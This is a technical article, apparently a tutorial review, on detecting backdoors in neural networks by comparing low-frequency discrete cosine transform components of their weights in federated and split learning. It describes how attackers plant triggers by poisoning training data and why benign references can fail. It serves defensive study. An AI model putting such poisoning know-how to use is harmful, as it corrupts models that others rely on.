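# Detecting Backdoored Neural Networks from the Low-Frequency Cosine Components of Their Weights

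## Backdoored models, shared training and the need for a benign reference

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chooses. On every other input the network behaves as its owner expects, so ordinary testing rarely reveals the backdoor. One family of defences looks for backdoors in the network's weights, the numbers that training sets. These defences rewrite the weights as a sum of slow and fast cosine waves, keep the slow (low-frequency) part, and compare it with the same part of networks that the defender presumes are free of backdoors. *FreqFed* (Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for federated learning, in which many parties train one model together. The method depends on the comparison as much as on the cosine waves, and the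 comparison works only under certain conditions.

### Weights, training and backdoors

A network that classifies images takes in pixel values and gives out one probability per class. In between, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds some constants and applies a simple non-linear function. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write this as

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

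where $a_{i-1}$ is the output of the layer below, $w_i$ the weights, $b_i$ the constants and $\phi$ the non-linear function. In the small digit-reading network that they used, the last layer connects 512 neurons to 10 possible digits, so its weights fill a table of 512 by 10, or 5,120 numbers. No entry carries a label that tells what it is for.

Training starts from random weights. The training program runs a small batch of labelled examples through the network, computes a loss $\ell$ that measures how wrong the answers were, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

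$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $b$ is the batch and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. After thousands of steps, the weights reflect the regularities in the training data, including any that an attacker put there.

Suppose an attacker wants an image classifier to label cars as birds on command. He adds the same patch of pixels to some of the training images and changes their labels to "bird". Because the patch always appears with that label, the model learns to associate the two. It still labels an ordinary photograph of a car "car", but switches to "bird" when the patch is added. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, ran an experiment of this kind on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with the pattern on 5 images in every training batch of 64. They also tested backdoors triggered by features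 of the scene instead of a patch, such as green cars or cars in front of a striped wall. Other triggers are too faint for people to see, such as those of the WaNet attack described in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025).

A backdoor can leave a network's accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged, so a buyer who checks accuracy on held-out images can miss it. Gu and colleagues backdoored a handwritten-digit classifier using a single bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger. Across 90 versions of the attack, one for each ordered pair of digits, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's chosen digit on at least 99.91% of the marked images. Their backdoored traffic-sign network read 90.3% of stop signs bearing a yellow square as speed-limit signs, but its average accuracy on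 clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor.

Untargeted poisoning is a cruder attack that only lowers the model's accuracy. When Fereidooni and colleagues had malicious clients scramble the labels of their CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell from 77.3% to 35.8%. An optimised version of the attack lowered it to 10.0%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Anyone who measures accuracy would notice such drops. With a pixel-pattern backdoor, the trigger worked every time on the undefended model, which still classified 85.5% of ordinary images correctly, against 92.1% without the attack. Only someone who knows what the clean model would have scored can detect that loss of 6.6 points. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because 49% of clients were malicious in the untargeted one and 30% in the backdoor one.

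### Federated learning and split learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning with phones in mind, whose owners' photos and typed messages are useful for training but too private to collect. A server sends the current model to a number of clients. Each client trains its copy on its own data and sends back the new weights, never the data. The server then computes the next global model by federated averaging:

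$$G_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{n_i}{n} W_i^t$$

Here $W_i^t$ denotes the weights from client $i$ in round $t$, $n_i$ is the number of its training examples, and $n$ is the total over all $K$ clients. A client with 300 examples counts three times as much as a client with 100. The server cannot check $n_i$, so a malicious client could exaggerate it. For this reason, *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, counts every client equally.

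All clients in a round start from the same global model $G_t$, so each client's update, $W_i^t - G_t$, comes from one stretch of training on that client's data. The shared start matters because any defence that compares weights needs them to correspond entry by entry, and two networks can do the same job without such a correspondence. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on separate samples of 600 images and averaged their weights. The average did better than either model on the full training set when both had started from the same random weights, but performed badly when they had started from different ones.

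Split learning divides the model between client and server. In the basic form described in *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018), a hospital runs the first few layers on its patients' images and sends the intermediate output to a server, which runs the rest. The server sends back only the gradients that the hospital needs to adjust its own layers. This greatly reduces the client's computation. In a comparison with 100 clients, each needed about 0.15 teraflops, against 29.4 for federated learning. In the U-shaped form, the client also holds the last layers, so the labels stay private too. *ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues, 2025) calls the three parts head, backbone and tail. The clients train in turn, each starting from the head and tail that the previous client trained. A malicious client can tamper with the parts it holds and influence the backbone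 through the gradients it sends to the server.

Both arrangements are meant to keep data private, but that privacy also protects an attacker. The federated server cannot check a client's images for wrong labels, and it cannot test a submitted model for the backdoor because only the attacker knows the trigger. Dao and colleagues also assume that the server has no clean test images, since a defence that requires them conflicts with the purpose of federated learning. Clients cannot see each other's data either, and in U-shaped split learning no party holds the complete model. A defender can therefore inspect only the weights of whole models in federated learning, and those of the backbone or the head and tail in split learning.

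The server may not have even that access. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point to secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server combine the clients' models without seeing any one of them. A server that inspects each client's model ordinarily cannot use this protocol.

### How experiments measure attack and defence

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Some papers, including *FreqFed*, call it backdoor accuracy. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model handles correctly. A good defence lowers the attack success rate to that of a clean model without changing main-task accuracy. A clean model's attack success rate is not always zero. In one test by Fereidooni and colleagues, every test image received the patch, including the roughly one in ten that already belonged to the attacker's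 chosen class, so a clean model scored 9.9%.

The strength of the attack also depends on the share of clients that are malicious and the share of their training examples that are poisoned with the trigger. In their main image tests, Fereidooni and colleagues make 30% of clients malicious and poison half of those clients' data. Dao and colleagues assume 10% malicious clients and poison 20 examples in each batch of 64, about 31%. A success rate from one set-up therefore cannot be assumed to hold in the other.

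The last variable is how much the clients' data differ. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every sample is drawn independently from the same distribution. Federated data are usually non-IID. For example, the photos on one person's phone are not representative of the photos people take in general. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) explains that clients may differ in their mix of labels, in how their inputs look, or in how much data they hold. Experimenters simulate these differences by dividing a standard dataset unevenly among clients. Fereidooni and colleagues assign each client a main label, then draw a fixed share of its examples, the "iid rate", from the whole dataset and the rest from that label alone. At a rate of 1.0 all clients hold similar data, while at 0.0 each client holds examples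 of only one label, such as cars. Dao and colleagues draw each client's mix of labels from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions, with its parameter set to 0.5. Lower values make the mixes more uneven.

### Three kinds of benign reference

A defender who has only a model's weights needs to compare them with the weights of one or more models without the backdoor, because no particular weight value indicates a backdoor.

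In federated learning, the obvious candidate for a benign reference is the majority of clients in the same round. Fereidooni and colleagues group the clients by similarity and keep the largest group, assuming that fewer than half are malicious. Their tests confirm that the method depends on this assumption, because it may accept the poisoned models and reject the benign ones once the malicious share reaches 50%.

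The assumption that most clients are benign has to hold in every round, not just across the whole population. In the CIFAR-10 set-up of *BackFed*, 10 of the 100 clients are malicious, and 10 clients are drawn at random each round. By simple counting, malicious clients fill at least half the places in about one round in 1,500, which gives about an 18% chance of it happening at least once in the benchmark's 300-round attack window. With 30 malicious clients, it would happen in roughly one round in seven.

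*SecureSplit* (2026) studies a form of split learning where the server judges the clients' intermediate outputs rather than their weights. It assumes that most training data are benign, which is related to assuming that most clients are honest. It argues that an attacker who poisoned most of the data would be noticed. Gu and colleagues provide some support for this, having found that errors on clean images rise with the share of backdoored ones. The argument is less convincing for clients, because an attacker who can enrol many fake phones could control most of the clients and still poison each one lightly.

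Even when honest clients are the majority, they must also resemble each other more than they resemble the malicious ones, or the largest group will not be theirs.

Clients in split learning train one after another, so the defender has no parallel group to compare. Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSplit*, and Sheybani and colleagues instead use earlier checkpoints, saved states of the same training run, as the reference. This requires a series of clean checkpoints. If the attacker had an undetected early turn, or several turns close together, the checkpoints may already contain the backdoor, and the next honest client then looks out of place. The defender must also distinguish the backdoor from ordinary training, which changes the weights at every turn. Sheybani and colleagues count this among the main obstacles, because each client starts from a different checkpoint, so their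 updates are not directly comparable.

Someone who downloads a finished model has no fellow clients or training history to compare it with, so the remaining option is a trusted copy of the model. The copy must really come from the publisher, and the publisher's training must have been clean, which a copy cannot prove. If the download should be identical to the copy, comparing their cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of the files, is enough. Comparing weights becomes useful when the suspect model has legitimately changed since, for example through further training for a new task.

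People do not always make even the simple check of comparing a file's hash with the published one. In 2017 Gu and colleagues found 22 entries with no hash in the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pretrained networks. For another model, Network in Network, the published hash did not match the file, and none of the model's 24 comments mentioned it. The mismatch was probably innocent. Gu and colleagues guessed that the author had updated the weights and forgotten to update the hash.

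Every kind of reference is difficult to use because honest models differ from it too. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report significant differences between the weights of individual clients' models under non-IID data. They add that a federated server should accept even models that differ greatly from the global one, since the system is meant to learn from unusual data. For example, an honest client that has only photographs of cars sends an unusual model. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues also say that non-IID data undermines robust aggregation, the family of averaging rules that discount outliers.

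The requirement fits in one line. Write $r$ for the reference and $d$ for some measure of distance between models. A cut-off $\tau$ separates the two groups only if

$$d(\text{honest}, r) < \tau < d(\text{backdoored}, r)$$

for nearly every model that the defender will meet. A method that clusters models instead of applying a cut-off needs a similar gap. If $d$ is the plain distance between weights, a client with unusual data can easily land on the wrong side. The proposal of Fereidooni and colleagues amounts to a different choice of $d$: compute the distance from the low-frequency cosine components alone, where they expect backdoored updates to stand apart from honest ones.

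## The discrete cosine transform of a weight array

To measure distance on low-frequency components alone, a defender first has to express the weights as a sum of cosine waves, using the discrete cosine transform (DCT). The DCT dates from 1974 and comes from signal compression. Strang (1999) notes in *The Discrete Cosine Transform* that the JPEG image format applies it to every 8 by 8 block of pixels. The transform works on any list of numbers, not only pixels, and returns another list of the same length.

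### A list of numbers

For a list $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_{N-1}$, the transform computes $N$ coefficients:

$$X_k = s_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\left(\frac{\pi k (2n+1)}{2N}\right), \qquad s_0 = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}}, \quad s_k = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}} \ \text{ for } k \ge 1$$

For each $k$, the cosine is a fixed wave sampled at $N$ points. Multiplying the list by the wave entry by entry and adding up the products measures how much of that wave the list contains. Wave 0 is flat, and wave $k$ goes through $k$ half-periods across the list, so a larger $k$ means a higher frequency. The DCT has eight types, which differ in how they treat the ends of the list. The formula above is type 2, or DCT-II, which is what "the DCT" generally means, according to the documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing.

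Take the list (4, 3, 2, 1). With $N = 4$, the scale factor is 0.5 for $k = 0$ and about 0.707 for the rest. The four coefficients are:

$$X_0 = 0.5\,(4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 5$$
$$X_1 \approx 0.707\,(4 \times 0.924 + 3 \times 0.383 - 2 \times 0.383 - 1 \times 0.924) \approx 2.23$$
$$X_2 \approx 0.707 \times 0.707\,(4 - 3 - 2 + 1) = 0$$
$$X_3 \approx 0.707\,(4 \times 0.383 - 3 \times 0.924 + 2 \times 0.924 - 1 \times 0.383) \approx 0.16$$

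A coefficient's energy is its square. The squares of the original numbers are 16, 9, 4 and 1, which sum to 30, as do the squares of the coefficients, about 25, 4.97, 0 and 0.03. Because the original numbers decrease steadily, almost all the energy is in the flat wave and the slowest non-flat one.

Other lists of four behave differently:

| List | $X_0$ | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
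| Constant (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0.77 | 0 | 1.85 |
| Spike in first place (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Spike in second place (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.27 | −0.50 | −0.65 |

A constant list has only a zero-frequency component. The alternating list changes sign at every step, and the highest-frequency cosine contains 85% of its energy. The rest is in other components because that cosine swings less at the ends of the list than in the middle, while the alternating list swings equally throughout.

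The spike is the most relevant example for weights because it shows what happens when a single weight changes. Its energy spreads over all four coefficients, in proportions that depend on the spike's position. The two slowest waves hold 68% of the energy when the spike is in the first position and 32% when it is in the second. MIT's lecture slides *Discrete Cosine Transform* (2025) give the same example with eight numbers, where moving the spike by one position changes the cosine coefficients but not the magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients.

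### A square array

Write the scaled waves as the rows of an $N$ by $N$ matrix $C$, with entries

$$C_{kn} = s_k \cos\left(\frac{\pi k(2n+1)}{2N}\right)$$

The transform of a list is then just $X = Cx$. For a square array of weights $W$, multiplying by $C$ on the left transforms every column, and multiplying by $C^\top$ on the right transforms every row of the result:

$$D = C\,W\,C^\top$$

Sheybani and colleagues use the two-dimensional transform in this form. The coefficient $D_{ij}$ measures how much of $W$ varies simultaneously as wave $i$ from top to bottom and as wave $j$ from left to right. $D_{00}$ is $N$ times the average weight. For a rectangular array, the transform uses two cosine matrices of different sizes, one for the columns and one for the rows.

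Here are the same four numbers in a 2 by 2 square:

$$C = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The coefficients are now 5, 1, 2 and 0 instead of 5, 2.23, 0 and 0.16, but their squares still sum to 30. So the total energy depends only on the numbers, while its division among frequencies also depends on their arrangement.

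### Invertibility, energy and linearity

The useful properties of the transform follow from one fact: the rows of $C$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so that $C C^\top = I$, the identity matrix. The MIT slides contain a direct proof. The product of two cosines is half the sum of two other cosines:

$$\cos a \cos b = \tfrac12 \cos(a-b) + \tfrac12 \cos(a+b)$$

Multiplying wave $k$ by wave $l$ and adding over the list therefore gives half the sum of wave $k-l$ plus half the sum of wave $k+l$. Any wave with a nonzero index sums to zero over the list. If the index is odd, the left half of the wave cancels the right half. If it is even, the samples are the horizontal coordinates of points spaced evenly around a circle, and these add up to zero. The total is therefore nonzero only when $k = l$, where it is $N$ for the flat wave and $N/2$ for every other wave. The factors $s_k$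 scale these totals to 1.

Strang prefers a proof that also explains the order of the waves. He starts from a symmetric matrix $A$ with 2 on the diagonal, −1 on either side of it, and 1 instead of 2 in the two end corners. The cosine waves are its eigenvectors, the vectors that $A$ only stretches, and the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with different stretching factors are perpendicular. The factor for wave $k$ is $2 - 2\cos(\pi k/N)$, which rises from 0 towards 4. Multiplying out $x^\top A x$ gives the squared differences between neighbours, so

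$$\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} (x_{n+1} - x_n)^2 = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left(2 - 2\cos\frac{\pi k}{N}\right) X_k^2$$

For (4, 3, 2, 1), both sides equal 3. The formula gives "frequency" an exact meaning for any list, including a list of weights. High-frequency energy is the energy in the jumps between adjacent entries.

**Invertibility.** Since $C$ is square, $C C^\top = I$ implies $C^\top C = I$. Multiplying $D = C W C^\top$ by $C^\top$ on the left and $C$ on the right gives back the weights:

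$$C^\top D\, C = W$$

The full set of coefficients therefore contains exactly the same information as the weights. Fereidooni and colleagues seem to suggest otherwise when they discuss an attacker who overwrites the low frequencies of a model with benign values and then applies the inverse transform. They write that the inverse transform "relies at several steps on approximations" and so changes those frequencies again. In exact arithmetic the inverse transform leaves them unchanged, and on a computer it should only introduce rounding errors. Their attacker also continues training after the replacement, which is a more plausible reason for the low frequencies to change.

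**Energy and distance.** For a list,

$$\lVert Cx \rVert^2 = x^\top C^\top C\, x = x^\top x = \lVert x \rVert^2$$

This is Parseval's identity. Replacing $x$ with $x - y$ shows that the transform preserves the distance between two lists. The same cancellation works for the product $x^\top y$, so the transform also preserves angles and the cosine distances that many defences use. For a square array, the same argument applies to the columns and then to the rows. Huang and Yang (2026), in *TASER*, a defence for swarms of drones that train a model together, point out that the transform therefore preserves the geometry of the original gradients. This raises the question of whether the transform can help detection at all.

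**Linearity.** Matrix multiplication distributes over subtraction, so for a client's weights $W$ and the global model $G$,

$$C(W - G)C^\top = C W C^\top - C G C^\top$$

The transform of an update is the transform of the new weights minus the transform of the old ones. This helps in comparing papers that transform different things. Fereidooni and colleagues often write of "updates", but their algorithm transforms the full weights that each client sends. The algorithm of Sheybani and colleagues transforms the change since the previous checkpoint. For two clients that started from the same weights $G$, the straight-line distance between them is the same either way, since $G$ cancels, but the angle differs. Two large weight vectors that share most of their content point in nearly the same direction, even if the small updates they contain point in opposite directions.

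Keeping only some of the coefficients weakens these guarantees. The low-frequency part is still a linear function of the weights, but it does not determine them. Its energy is at most that of all the coefficients. Two models are at most as far apart in the low-frequency part as in their weights, and they can be much closer.

### Why cosines, and when they compress well

The better-known Fourier transform also splits a list into waves, but its coefficients are complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Sheybani and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer the DCT, which uses only real numbers.

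The two transforms also treat the ends of the list differently. The Fourier transform treats the list as one period of an endlessly repeating signal, so (4, 3, 2, 1) jumps from 1 back up to 4 at each repeat, and representing that jump requires fast waves. The DCT in effect reflects the list first, so the sequence runs 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and repeats without a jump. Scaled to preserve energy, the Fourier coefficients of (4, 3, 2, 1) are 5, $1-i$, 1 and $1+i$. Apart from the average, the list has 5 units of energy. The Fourier transform puts 1 of them at its highest frequency, while the DCT puts 4.97 of them into its slowest non-flat wave.

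Engineers call this concentration of energy in a few coefficients "energy compaction." The best possible transform for this purpose is the Karhunen-Loève transform, which fits its waves to sample data instead of using fixed ones. The University of New Mexico's *Compressing a 1D Discrete Signal* describes how to do this for a one-dimensional signal. The signal is cut into blocks of eight values, and the mean is subtracted. The waves are the eigenvectors of the resulting 8 by 8 covariance matrix, which records how each pair of positions varies together.

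That is hardly practical for whole models, because a model with a million weights would need a covariance matrix with a trillion entries. The server would also have to estimate that matrix from a handful of clients, some of them malicious. The DCT needs no data and uses the same cosine waves for every client in every round.

Sheybani and colleagues justify the DCT by its closeness to the Karhunen-Loève transform. The closeness is real, but it holds for a particular class of signals. Strang explains that the inventors of the DCT derived it for signals in which the covariance between positions $j$ and $k$ is

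$$\rho^{|j-k|}$$

with $\rho$ close to 1. In such a signal each value is a good guide to the next, and the correlation fades slowly with distance. A row of pixels in a photograph is a reasonable example.

The amount of compression depends strongly on $\rho$. For four numbers with mean zero and $\rho = 0.9$, the flat wave alone holds 88% of the expected energy. If $\rho = 0$, neighbours are unrelated and the covariance matrix is the identity, which the transform leaves unchanged because $C I C^\top = I$. Each coefficient then holds 25% of the expected energy, so the transform compresses nothing, and the Karhunen-Loève transform would do no better. The theory therefore supports using the DCT on weights only to the extent that neighbouring weights in the array resemble each other, which depends partly on how the weights are ordered.

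### From a network to an array

A network's weights come in tables of different shapes, but the DCT takes a single list or rectangular table as input. There are several ways to build one from the weights.

Transforming one filter at a time is the most natural approach. In an image network, a filter is a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, that slides across the picture. Adjacent weights in the grid multiply adjacent pixels, so a slow wave across a filter means much the same as a slow wave across a photograph. But a 3 by 3 filter has only nine coefficients, and a large network has thousands of filters.

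Another option is to transform one layer's weight matrix at a time, with a row for every output neuron and a column for every input neuron. The last layer of the small digit-reading network described earlier would be a 10 by 512 matrix. The transform then never mixes weights from different layers, but the adjacency of two weights means less, because the order of the neurons within a layer is usually arbitrary.

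Huang and Yang flatten each gradient into one long list and apply the one-dimensional transform. Sheybani and colleagues instead pack all the weights that a client holds, the head and the tail of the split model, into one square matrix. If the client holds $n$ weights, the side of the square is

$$N = \lceil \sqrt{n}\, \rceil$$

the square root rounded up. A client with 1,000,000 weights gets a matrix of exactly 1,000 by 1,000. For most other numbers some cells are left over, and they need a filler such as zeros. The algorithm of Fereidooni and colleagues also works on one square matrix of coefficients per model, although it contains no step that shows how the layers fill the square. Their light version of ResNet-18, an image network, has about 2.7 million weights, which would make the side about 1,644.

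Packing is convenient, but it creates neighbours that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose the head has five weights, $a_1$ to $a_5$, and the tail has four, $b_1$ to $b_4$. Filling the square row by row, as software usually does, gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} a_1 & a_2 & a_3 \\ a_4 & a_5 & b_1 \\ b_2 & b_3 & b_4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now $a_3$ is directly above $b_1$, $a_4$ above $b_2$ and $a_5$ above $b_3$. The two-dimensional transform treats the weights in each pair as adjacent, although they are at opposite ends of the network, with the server's entire backbone between them.

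The weight directly below position $p$ is the one at position $p + N$, so $N$ vertical pairs straddle each boundary between layers, provided that both layers have at least $N$ weights. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, that is 1,000 pairs per boundary. A list of 64 constants in the middle of the matrix is affected more, since every entry has values from outside the list directly above and below it. In Huang and Yang's long list, only one adjacent pair straddles each boundary, though the list's lowest-frequency cosines still span the whole model.

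Even within a layer, the packing changes which weights are adjacent. A 3 by 3 filter becomes nine consecutive entries in a row, so weights that were vertically adjacent in the filter end up three places apart horizontally. With a side of 1,000, the entry below any of them usually belongs to a filter 111 further on. Adding a single weight to the million would increase the side to 1,001 and give every weight new vertical neighbours.

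The comparison between clients is still consistent. They all train the same architecture, so the packing puts each weight in the same cell for every client, and a given coefficient is the same weighted sum of weights in every model. But what counts as "low-frequency" in a packed matrix depends partly on the packing. The coefficient for a wave that falls slowly from the top of the matrix to the bottom measures a difference between early and late layers, and there is no obvious reason to call that a smooth pattern in the network.

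### The low-frequency triangle

In the coefficient matrix $D$, the slow waves are in the upper left corner. Fereidooni and colleagues keep the coefficients whose indices satisfy

$$i + j \le \lfloor N/2 \rfloor$$

and discard the rest. The condition marks off a right-angled triangle with two sides of length $N/2$, so its area is $\tfrac12 (N/2)^2 = N^2/8$, or one eighth of the square.

The exact count is slightly higher. For even $N$, row $i$ contributes $N/2 - i + 1$ coefficients, for $i$ from 0 to $N/2$, and adding them up gives

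$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac N2 + 1\right)\left(\frac N2 + 2\right) = \frac{N^2}{8} + \frac{3N}{4} + 1$$

A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has 125,751 low-frequency coefficients, or 12.6% of the total. The 1,644 by 1,644 matrix of the light ResNet-18 has 339,076, so each client's low-frequency vector is still very long. The percentage is higher in small arrays, where the edge terms matter more. An 8 by 8 block has 15 low-frequency coefficients out of 64, or 23%. Sheybani and colleagues use a strict inequality, $i + j < N/2$, which gives 10 for the 8 by 8 block and 125,250 for the 1,000 by 1,000 matrix.

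If neighbouring weights are unrelated and average zero, every coefficient has the same expected energy, so the triangle holds about 12.5% of the total because it contains one eighth of the coefficients. Energy is concentrated at low frequencies only if the triangle's share is larger than this.

The cut-off is also high. The wave at the end of the triangle's long edge has $N/2$ half-periods across $N$ weights, so it changes sign every two weights. In the 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, "low frequency" therefore includes a wave that changes sign 500 times.

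### The constants printed in the FreqFed paper

The energy arithmetic above relies on the scale factors $s_k$, which differ from those in the formula that Fereidooni and colleagues print. For an $M$ by $N$ matrix, they give the factor in each direction as $\sqrt{2/(MN)}$ when the index is 0 and as 1 otherwise. For an orthonormal transform, whose waves are perpendicular and have length 1, the correct factors in one direction are $\sqrt{1/M}$ when the index is 0 and $\sqrt{2/M}$ otherwise. In the other direction, they are $\sqrt{1/N}$ and $\sqrt{2/N}$.

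For a square matrix, the printed formula compares with the orthonormal one as follows:

| Coefficients | Printed value divided by orthonormal value |
|---|---|
| Both indices at least 1 | $N/2$ |
| Exactly one index 0 | 1 |
| Both indices 0 | $2/N$ |

For a 2 by 2 matrix all three ratios are 1, so a check on the smallest example would not catch the problem. With a side of 1,000, the first row and first column come out 500 times too small relative to the interior, and the corner coefficient 250,000 times too small. The transform is still linear and invertible, but no longer preserves energy, distances or angles. A cosine distance computed from it would almost ignore the patterns that vary in only one direction. The first row and column contain 1,001 of the 125,751 coefficients in the triangle, so the damage would be slight if energy is spread evenly and considerable if most of it is in the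 slowest waves.

This may well be a misprint. The two-dimensional DCT is often written with the factor $2/\sqrt{MN}$ in front of the whole sum and a division by $\sqrt 2$ for each index that is 0, and the printed constants look like a garbled version of that. Huang and Yang print an unscaled formula in their introduction to the DCT and the orthonormal one in their method, so loose scaling appears in more than one paper.

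Anyone who reproduces these methods also has to choose a scaling in software. By default, SciPy computes twice the plain cosine sum, which turns (4, 3, 2, 1) into about 20, 6.31, 0 and 0.45. This makes the first coefficient too large by a factor of $\sqrt 2$ relative to the others, and in two dimensions the corner coefficient is too large by a factor of 2. The option `norm='ortho'` gives the orthonormal version, which is about 5, 2.23, 0 and 0.16.

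## What low and high frequencies mean in a set of weights

It is hard to say why low frequencies deserve special attention. The usual answer starts from a claim about untampered networks. Fereidooni and colleagues state that most of the energy in a model's weights lies in the low-frequency components, and they keep those components because they consider them the most important. Huang and Yang add an interpretation for gradients, in which low frequencies capture smooth, global patterns and high frequencies capture rapid local variation, much of it noise. Both statements are roughly true of a photograph, where low frequencies capture the sky and hills and high frequencies capture the grass.

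The evidence for weights is weaker than the confident wording suggests. Fereidooni and colleagues do not measure the spectrum of any model, but cite two papers. One is a 2018 article by Wang, Xu and colleagues that grew out of *CNNpack*, a 2016 method for compressing image networks. The other, *Learning in the Frequency Domain* (2020) by Xu, Qin and colleagues, converts images to cosine coefficients before feeding them to a network, so it provides no evidence about weights.

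Every cosine wave spans the entire array, so high-frequency waves are not inherently local. They describe local detail in JPEG because JPEG first cuts the picture into 8 by 8 blocks. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of weights, the highest-frequency wave spans all million entries. High-frequency energy then measures differences between adjacent weights throughout the matrix, and what those differences mean depends on why the weights are adjacent.

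### Filters that look like small pictures

Adjacent weights in a convolution filter multiply adjacent pixels, which tend to be alike in natural images. Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2015) argue in *Compressing Convolutional Neural Networks* that trained filters are smooth for this reason. Their compression method, FreshNets, relies on this smoothness and is the best available evidence for the low-frequency premise.

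FreshNets takes the two-dimensional DCT of each filter separately. It groups the coefficients into frequency bands by the sum of their indices, $i + j$, the same sum that Fereidooni and colleagues later used to select their triangle of coefficients. A 5 by 5 filter has nine bands, from 0 to 8. Within each band, a hash function (a fixed rule that scatters entries pseudo-randomly over a set of buckets) assigns each coefficient of each filter in the layer to a bucket. All the coefficients in a bucket share one trained value, apart from a sign. The low bands get more buckets relative to their number of coefficients, so fewer of them share each value. Training adjusts the shared values directly. This is easy because the transform is linear, so the gradient for the coefficients is the DCT of the gradient for the weights.

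Chen and colleagues tested the method on a network with five convolutional layers of 5 by 5 filters, about 1.2 million weights in all, and one fully connected layer of about 40,000. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| How the convolutional layers were compressed | 1/16 of the size | 1/64 of the size |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 14.91 | 14.37 |
| Fewer filters | 54.87 | – |
| Only the lowest frequencies of each filter | 30.45 | – |
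| Low-rank decomposition | 23.23 | 34.35 |
| Hashing the weights, without a DCT | 24.70 | 43.08 |
| FreshNets | 21.42 | 30.79 |

The last two rows make the fairest comparison, because both methods use the same hashing trick. Applying it to frequencies lowers the error by 3.3 points at one sixteenth of the size and by 12.3 points at one sixty-fourth. A second experiment, on a smaller network, showed that the low frequencies matter more in these filters. It varied only how the buckets were divided among the frequency bands. On average over six sizes, giving the low frequencies more buckets worked better than an even split, and giving the high frequencies more worked worst.

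FreshNets beats the alternatives less consistently than Chen and colleagues claim. At one sixteenth of the original size, plain hashing did better than FreshNets on two of their eight datasets, both made of handwritten digits with a superimposed background. At one sixty-fourth, FreshNets was the worst of the three compression methods on one of those two.

Their figures also show that the high frequencies matter. The networks in the row "only the lowest frequencies" kept one or two of the 25 coefficients in each filter and set the rest to zero, and their error on CIFAR-10 doubled. FreshNets had the same number of trained values but kept some for every frequency, and it did better on all eight datasets. Fereidooni and colleagues use a less drastic cut-off, which would keep 6 of the 25 coefficients in a single 5 by 5 filter.

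Chen and colleagues support the smoothness of filters with pictures of one filter beside its spectrum and of a set of first-layer filters from a network trained on digits. They do not report what share of a trained network's energy lies at low frequencies. They also impose the parameter sharing before training starts, so their results show that networks can do well with fewer parameters for high frequencies. This is slightly different from showing that ordinary training produces low-frequency weights on its own. They apply the DCT only to the convolution filters, and in every row of the table the fully connected layer is hashed without a transform.

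Compressibility is weak evidence that low frequencies are special, because weights can be redundant in many ways. *Deep k-Means* (2018) compressed the same network to one sixteenth of its size by grouping similar weights into clusters that share values, then retraining. Accuracy fell by 1.30 points, compared with 6.51 for FreshNets. Without retraining, Deep k-Means lost 5.95 points.

*CNNpack*, which Fereidooni and colleagues cite, supports their claim less directly than FreshNets does. It treats filters as images, transforms them, and splits each one into a part shared with similar filters and an individual remainder. It then discards the coefficients with little energy, whatever their frequency, so a filter made of one strong, fast wave would compress just as well as one made of a strong, slow wave.

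NIPS, the conference now called NeurIPS, published its referees' reports on *CNNpack*. Several referees praise the results, and one calls them exceptionally good. Another objects that weight matrices look quite different from images, particularly when training includes weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. Such matrices often contain many near-zero entries, the referee writes, and a method that simply drops those entries needs no transform. The same referee points out that *CNNpack* compressed one large image network, AlexNet, only slightly more than a baseline of pruning, rounding and standard coding did, and compressed another, VGG16, slightly less. The DCT did provide a worthwhile gain in speed.

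A third referee noticed that AlexNet and VGG have most of their weights in fully connected layers, and could not tell how a method designed for filters handled those layers. The referee also asked what happens as filters shrink from 11 by 11 to 1 by 1. A 1 by 1 filter has a single weight, so its cosine transform is just that weight.

### Whole networks written as a few cosines

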